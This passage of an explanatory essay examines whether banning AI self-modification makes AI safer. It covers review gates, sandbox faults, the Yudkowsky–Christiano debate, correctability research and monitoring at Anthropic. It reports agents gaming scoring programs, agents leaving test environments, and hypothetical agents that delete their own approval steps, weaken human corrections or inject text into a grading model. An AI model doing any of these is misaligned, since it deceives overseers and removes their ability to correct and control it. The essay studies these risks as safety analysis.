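4. It rejects the new version if the score on either group falls by more than 0.03, or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run.
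5. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel doesn't activate the new version until a person has reviewed it.

The system is meant to produce large gains, but a person reviews them because a sudden jump can also mean that an agent has found a fault in the test. The reviewer can look for such a fault before later versions inherit the exploit.

Only one change that the system derived itself has gone through these checks. It added four short pieces of advice to the notes, such as avoiding searches that earlier runs had tried. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the three development tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the other two. But the new version cost 2.02 times as much, so the kernel rejected it. All the system's scientific results came from the original genome. The design has therefore never had to stop a dangerous edit, and no gain has been large enough to need a review.

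Five tasks are also too few to distinguish a small improvement from luck. Wei and colleagues give a rule for accepting changes that can be applied here. For one comparison on m fresh, independent tasks, with scores between 0 and 1, a measured gain g is real with 95% confidence if

g > √(2 ln 20 / m), or roughly m > 6/g².

A gain of 0.3 would need 67 tasks, and the gain of 0.017 would need about 21,000. The formula is for the worst case, so less variable results would need fewer tasks. Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach prevents tampering, but the owners still have to provide enough tests.

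The agents exploited the scoring programs four times without touching a file in the kernel. In one task, they had to build the smallest possible neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers. One agent turned four of its network's five adjustable numbers into fixed constants in the code and claimed that the network needed only one. In another task, agents searched for planets by looking for dips in the brightness of stars. The scoring program set no limit on the credit for isolated dips, so one agent submitted 240 of them. In two of the four cases, the agents disclosed the trick in their notes or messages.

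One error was in the scoring program. In a mode where agents choose the problem and write the test, one agent tried to reduce the number of comparisons in a fixed procedure for sorting 31 items. It entered the scale backwards, so procedures with fewer comparisons scored lower. A procedure with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The kernel's checks and a second agent's audit both missed the mistake, which did no harm only because no agent found a better procedure.

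Ganesan saw no attempt to read the hidden data or leave a sandbox, but he did not search the records systematically for one. He considers the harness a bigger remaining risk than the agents, because the hidden tests were only as good as the scoring programs he had written.

### What people and programs take out

The sandbox restricts the coding agent's code only while that code runs inside it. The agent usually produces a patch, which the team merges into software that runs somewhere else. A bad line of code in the container can damage only a copy of the project, but once the team merges it, it runs on the company's website with the website's permissions.

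The project may be the agent's own harness. Suppose the team asks the agent to make the harness faster. The agent edits a copy in its container, the team merges the patch, and the next session runs on the new version. The isolation worked, but the agent still changed the code that governs it, because the team merged its edit from the container. If the patch also removed the request for approval, only the team's review could have caught it. The documentation for HyperAgents advises users to read every edit before the next generation starts, which is feasible while the edits are small and few. Zhang and colleagues, who built the hyperagents, warn that such systems could eventually change faster than people can supervise them.

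Information can also cross the boundary in a less obvious way, when a person copies it. The container kept nothing between sessions, but in most of the Infinity Machine's projects, Ganesan updated the task notes after each session with a list of what the agents had already measured. He reports that this was the main way agents in one session learned from the last.

Closing the sandbox doesn't undo the effects of an agent's output once other people have adopted it. Wei and colleagues describe how a workaround that suits one team can spread to others with different data and permissions. The company then has to find everyone who uses the workaround, withdraw it and repair whatever depended on it. They also recommend keeping a robot's emergency stops and its limits on speed and force outside the code that agents can edit, because restoring the old software changes only the robot's future movements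 and can't undo an injury it has already caused.

The evaluator also takes something out of the sandbox, because it usually has to run the agent's code to test it. *Avalon-M1* describes one option that would make tampering inside the sandbox irrelevant, but would run the agent's code next to the reference answers on a machine with network access. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes another system for automated research, which avoids this by testing a copy of each solution in a separate container. That container has no network connection, except on two supported platforms where the software can't disable it.

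### Persuasion

A sandbox can limit how much text a coding agent outputs, but it can't stop that text from persuading the user to do something the agent isn't permitted to do itself, much as a web page can persuade a visitor to install a program. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. For example, an agent that has misunderstood a security check may advise the user to turn the check off.

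A language model that grades the agent's work can be misled in a similar way. In sudo L7, the grader receives the output of the agent's tests as evidence, and the agent could write output that looks like part of the grading instructions. Markers therefore show where the output begins and ends, so that the grader can distinguish it from the instructions.

Owners can make persuasion harder by limiting what an agent can output. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so it may be wrong but can't contain an argument or a program. A patch that has to pass an independent test gives an agent less room to persuade than a report that a manager acts on directly. Such limits also make a coding agent less useful, since people want it largely for its code and explanations.

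### Faults in the sandbox

Some faults in real sandboxes are ordinary configuration mistakes. *CORAL* (2026), which describes a group of agents that search for better programs, states that the agents can't read the grader's code. But according to *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), which compares CORAL with another system, CORAL's default setup puts a link to that code in every agent's workspace and lets the agents read it. The two papers may describe different versions or settings. Either way, an owner has to test the running installation and can't rely on a general description of the boundary. Sandman's service does some of this automatically by comparing the network access, user account, and time and memory limits with the owners' declared settings before each grading run.

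Other faults are in the isolating software itself, and even a careful owner may not know about them. According to the HyperAgents documentation, its Docker containers meaningfully reduce risk but are "not a complete security boundary", and code inside them may still be able to make network requests. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that AI agents had left their test environments earlier that year.

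Owners can prepare for a fault in the sandbox by leaving little for an escaped agent to find. The HyperAgents documentation recommends using a separate computer or virtual machine that holds no sensitive data and only the passwords the experiment needs. If the coding agent escaped its container on such a machine, it might still reach its harness, but it would not find the key to the company's website.

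## Would forbidding self-modification make AI safer?

A ban on self-modification could stop the coding agent from deleting its own approval step, but it would not stop AI systems from designing other AI systems. How much safety the ban adds depends on whether an AI that changes itself is more dangerous than one that helps build the next model. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), disagreed about this on the reference site Arbital. Yudkowsky set out the case for an AI that doesn't improve itself on the page *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, and Christiano replied in the comments.

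### An AI that people still understand

Yudkowsky imagines that the first AI powerful enough to change the course of history uses only algorithms people already understand. It is powerful because it runs on a very large computer cluster, and it does not modify itself extensively. Such an AI might work out how proteins fold and design nanotechnology while its builders continuously watch its processes and the problems it is trying to solve.

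The main argument for this design is that it makes the AI easier to monitor. Engineers build monitoring tools for a particular kind of algorithm, based on how it represents plans. If an AI replaces its algorithm, it may represent plans differently, and the old tools may miss a dangerous one. If the algorithm stays the same, the tools keep working, and nobody has to show that they would work after every possible rewrite. Yudkowsky expects several other problems to become much simpler too, such as limiting dangerous abilities.

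His proposal would not ban all self-change. He accepts that one could say a neural network in training is "improving itself", but he doesn't object to such training because people still understand the algorithm afterwards. Another commenter asked about an AI that finds new features in its data, trains itself on them and gradually replaces the features its designers supplied. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the answer should depend on whether people can still follow what the AI is doing.

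Today's language models meet his condition only in part. Their developers know the training algorithm, but they can't read a model's plans directly from its billions of weights, so monitoring is difficult even if a model never changes itself. Frozen weights still help, because what researchers learn about them remains true.

Yudkowsky also warns that intending to build such an AI doesn't guarantee that it will stay that way. People can't rewrite their own brains, but they built calculators because they wanted to do arithmetic differently from the way they naturally do it. An AI that would prefer to think very differently from the way it does might build similar aids out of whatever it can reach. Its builders would have to supervise it constantly and might still miss some cases. The coding agent's dates.py is a modest aid of this kind.

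### Christiano's reply

Christiano sees no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems that design and build AI. People already use powerful computational tools to develop AI, and these tools will improve until human help no longer speeds up the work. People may understand the resulting systems better or worse, depending on the tools.

His central claim is that if people can align the AI systems of year N, letting those systems help design their successors doesn't make it much harder to align the systems of year N + 1. An aligned AI that helps design its successor is a capable assistant working for the people who made it.

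An AI could design a new AI without permission, but Christiano argues that such an AI is already out of control, so the failure happened earlier, when its builders failed to align it. He allows an exception if AI systems can become powerful very quickly. A small failure inside a careful project could then produce a rival that grows or hides until it threatens the whole project, and a ban on self-modification might keep that local failure from becoming a catastrophe.

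He also argued that a project that refuses AI help with AI design will progress more slowly, and that competitors will overtake it unless everyone agrees to go slowly. He thought this approach would fail unless the world became convinced that the situation was extraordinarily dire.

### Will AI help with alignment as much as with capability?

Christiano suspected that the real disagreement was over whether AI systems might become very good at making AI more capable long before they could do much to help control it. Yudkowsky said this was the danger he had in mind. He compared AI development to building a rocket, which he thought was harder to steer than to fuel. His example was Eurisko, a program that improved itself to some extent, while its creator, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had to handle every problem of control. Yudkowsky expected AI systems that create other AI algorithms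 to help "not at all" with alignment, unless people had already fully solved those systems' own alignment.

Christiano was not convinced. He agreed that researchers can often test whether a change makes an AI more capable, but may have to ask a person whether it makes the AI better aligned. Relying on people could become a serious obstacle if AI systems work very fast or become too advanced for people to judge. But he thought this meant only that people have a comparative advantage in alignment work, and he saw a good chance of working around the problem.

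He also conceded that each new design is another chance for something to go wrong, and that an error can carry over into later designs, so keeping the same design for longer can make control easier. In his view, this trades some efficiency for some safety, while Yudkowsky thought the difference was one of kind.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an experiment that counts against the answer "not at all". The AI company gave agents built on its Claude models an open problem in alignment research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap the agents closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

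However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so this was alignment work that an AI can check by experiment. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about alignment work that has no such score.

Figures on computing power are only indirect evidence, because they show how a company divides its resources but not how much progress it makes with them. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because work that served safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues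 (2026) point out that existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capability more than safety, and they propose measures that might.

### Staying correctable

Wang and colleagues give a different reason to restrict self-modification, one that applies even when an agent is behaving well. They argue that a safe agent must remain "teachable", meaning that people can still correct it after any changes it is allowed to make to itself. Teachability depends on what the agent can represent, how it learns and which edits it accepts. If the agent can change any of these, its current behaviour is poor evidence that people will be able to correct it later.

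An agent might lose its representation of consent, for instance, because the concept doesn't improve its score. When people later correct it about consent, it may treat the correction as noise or as an isolated exception.

A change in how the agent learns could be harder to notice. In one of their examples, an agent learns both from success at its tasks and from human correction. In simplified form,

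change in the agent = (a × task signal) + (b × correction).

Suppose each edit the agent makes to its learning rule leaves a unchanged and halves b. After ten edits, b is 1/1,024 of its original value, so a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect. The agent may keep getting better at its tasks during these edits. If it also decides which edits to accept, it can reject an edit that would restore b.

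Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent might weaken correction without resisting anyone, simply because correction tends to lower its expected reward. They support the argument with theory and a small synthetic study, but don't claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems. They also note that ordinary neural networks that don't edit themselves can still lose some of their ability to learn, so banning self-modification would not guarantee that an AI stays correctable.

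The coding agent can't change how its provider trains the weights, but its users correct it mainly through the instruction and memory files. If it edited its harness to load only the ten newest notes, the users' older corrections would no longer have any effect, even though the agent might still pass every programming test.

Under this argument, Christiano's starting condition is harder to check. An agent that people can no longer correct doesn't count as safely aligned, but people might believe it is because it behaved well in every test. Its successor could then inherit the fault.

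One commenter in a forum discussion thought that safe self-modification poses much the same problems as safe learning, since learning changes an agent too. The practical difference, in the commenter's view, is that an AI can hardly do without learning, while its designers could probably switch off deeper self-modification, at least until the AI was advanced enough to solve the problem itself. Designers can use the three components that Wang and colleagues identify to decide more precisely what to switch off. For example, an agent could keep learning facts while a program it can't edit controls how it learns from corrections.

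### Three systems that improve one another

A participant in the online debate described three AI systems, where A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. None of them edits itself, but the participant thought there was a good case for calling the whole arrangement self-improving.

Suppose the three systems are coding agents, where A can edit B's harness, B can edit C's, and C can edit A's. A changes B's instructions so that B puts speed first. B then rewrites C so that C removes whatever slows the other agents down, and C deletes the approval step from A's harness. A's edit to B has therefore led to the removal of A's own approval step, even though A never had permission to write to its own files.

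The three agents may still be safer than one agent that edits itself. If they use different models, C might refuse an edit that A would have accepted. If all three use the same model with similar instructions, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

An engineer can detect such a loop by drawing an arrow from each system to every system it can change. An agent that edits itself has an arrow to itself, and the arrows between the three agents form a loop. A rule against loops would forbid both. But it would allow an agent to build a new agent, which builds another, and so on, because no arrow leads back. To stop that, a rule would have to forbid AI systems from working on AI at all.

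| Case | Ban on editing oneself | Ban on loops | Ban on AI work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the approval step from its own harness | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| A, B and C rewrite one another | Allows it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| An agent builds a successor, which builds the next | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |
| A model writes code for the next model, and engineers approve it | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |

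### AI research by AI

The last case in the table is now ordinary practice at Anthropic. The company reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

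Claude is strongest when someone else sets the goal. In one test, it had to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Its average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

AI is weaker at choosing what to do. Anthropic asked models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A judge model that could see how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

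In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a scale for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and none reached AL5. Anthropic produced these figures about itself, using AI to help rate AI's work, and there is no standard method for checking them.

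None of this requires Claude to edit itself. The running model's weights do not change while it writes code and runs experiments for a later model, so a ban on self-modification would not affect the 26%.

Even if self-modification were forbidden, the human understanding that Yudkowsky wanted to preserve may still shrink. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The company reports that code review by its staff has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now helps, but a retrospective test found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site.

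### What developers' thresholds measure

AI developers publish safety frameworks that call for stronger precautions when a model reaches certain thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two thresholds for "AI self-improvement". A model reached the lower one if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reached the higher one if it was a superhuman research agent, or if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months.

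Neither threshold mentions a system that edits its own code. A model could cross both even if it couldn't edit any of the files that determine its behaviour, and a weak agent that rewrote its whole harness every night might cross neither.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has a threshold for speed, which it calls "dramatic acceleration". In November 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that this threshold "has already been crossed". The blogger Zvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes her comment (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Anthropic had not yet given its own judgment, but one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, promised a report on the question within weeks, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

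The speed of AI research is hard to measure reliably. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for using a survey, because METR had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. It also criticises the report for overlooking the danger of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated. METR later found that Anthropic's August 2026 public risk report understated the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

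Another approach is to measure the models themselves. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). On OpenAI's test data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. The measure is the same whether people or AI systems built the model. But the post concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value, so limiting perplexity would not directly limit any particular danger.

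### What a ban would cost

The person who proposed a non-self-modifying AI in the online debate admitted that it couldn't repair its own bugs, though it might report them. The proposer doubted that an AI with too many bugs for people to fix could work well enough to fix them all without adding more. That doubt looks weaker now. In April 2026, by Anthropic's account, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's software a thousandfold, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. But Claude was repairing the company's software, so a ban on self-modification would not necessarily have prevented this.

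The Darwin Gödel Machine gives a rough idea of how much a narrow ban would limit performance gains. Without self-editing, its improvement on SWE-bench was about a third smaller.

A ban on all AI work on AI would slow development far more. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase from 1 to 2, Anthropic would advance at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without it. The slowdown could be larger, because the company already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

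Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

Slower progress might make AI safer by giving people more time to study each model. But a participant in the online debate objected that self-improving systems would overtake a safe AI that couldn't improve itself, making its safety worthless. Yudkowsky's proposal faces the same difficulty. He thought it would matter mainly if a well-funded organisation could give up the benefits of hard-to-understand AI-designed AI and still stay ahead of smaller competitors. Nobody knew whether that was possible, which is one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked, didn't confine its research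 to designs that followed his proposal.

Anthropic similarly argues that if one company pauses, another takes the lead, so a useful pause would require several leading companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A ban on using AI to develop AI might be even harder to verify, because inspectors would have to distinguish an agent improving a model from one writing ordinary software.

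By November 2026, the agreement that Christiano thought unlikely had gained some support. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a voluntary global slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had backed it. President Trump and the head of the chip maker Nvidia opposed it.

### Narrower rules

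Rules about particular changes could keep more of the benefits. One such rule would protect people's ability to correct the system. Wang and colleagues propose testing how strongly a system responds to a fixed batch of corrections. The coding agent's owners could give the old and new versions the same 20 corrections, then test both on new tasks where those corrections apply. If the old version followed them on 18 tasks and the new one on 11, the owners would reject the new version, even if it wrote better code. Wang and colleagues also suggest reserving part of a system's capacity to learn for future corrections, so that ordinary training can't use it up.

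Another rule would separate proposing a change from accepting it, as the Infinity Machine does, but would also apply when an agent edits other agents or future models. This would cover the loop of three systems, since A's edit to B would need the same approval as an edit to A. The people who approve changes would need enough time to understand them.

A third would require checks on what agents do while they work on AI. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and a monitoring system screened each action before it took place. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards, and people examined about 50 high-priority cases a week. These figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

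Such checks can fail, so people also need a way to stop an AI that gets past them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes plans for this as less developed than those for other dangers. It suggests work on ways to detect AI systems that act outside their developers' control and to contain them or shut them down.
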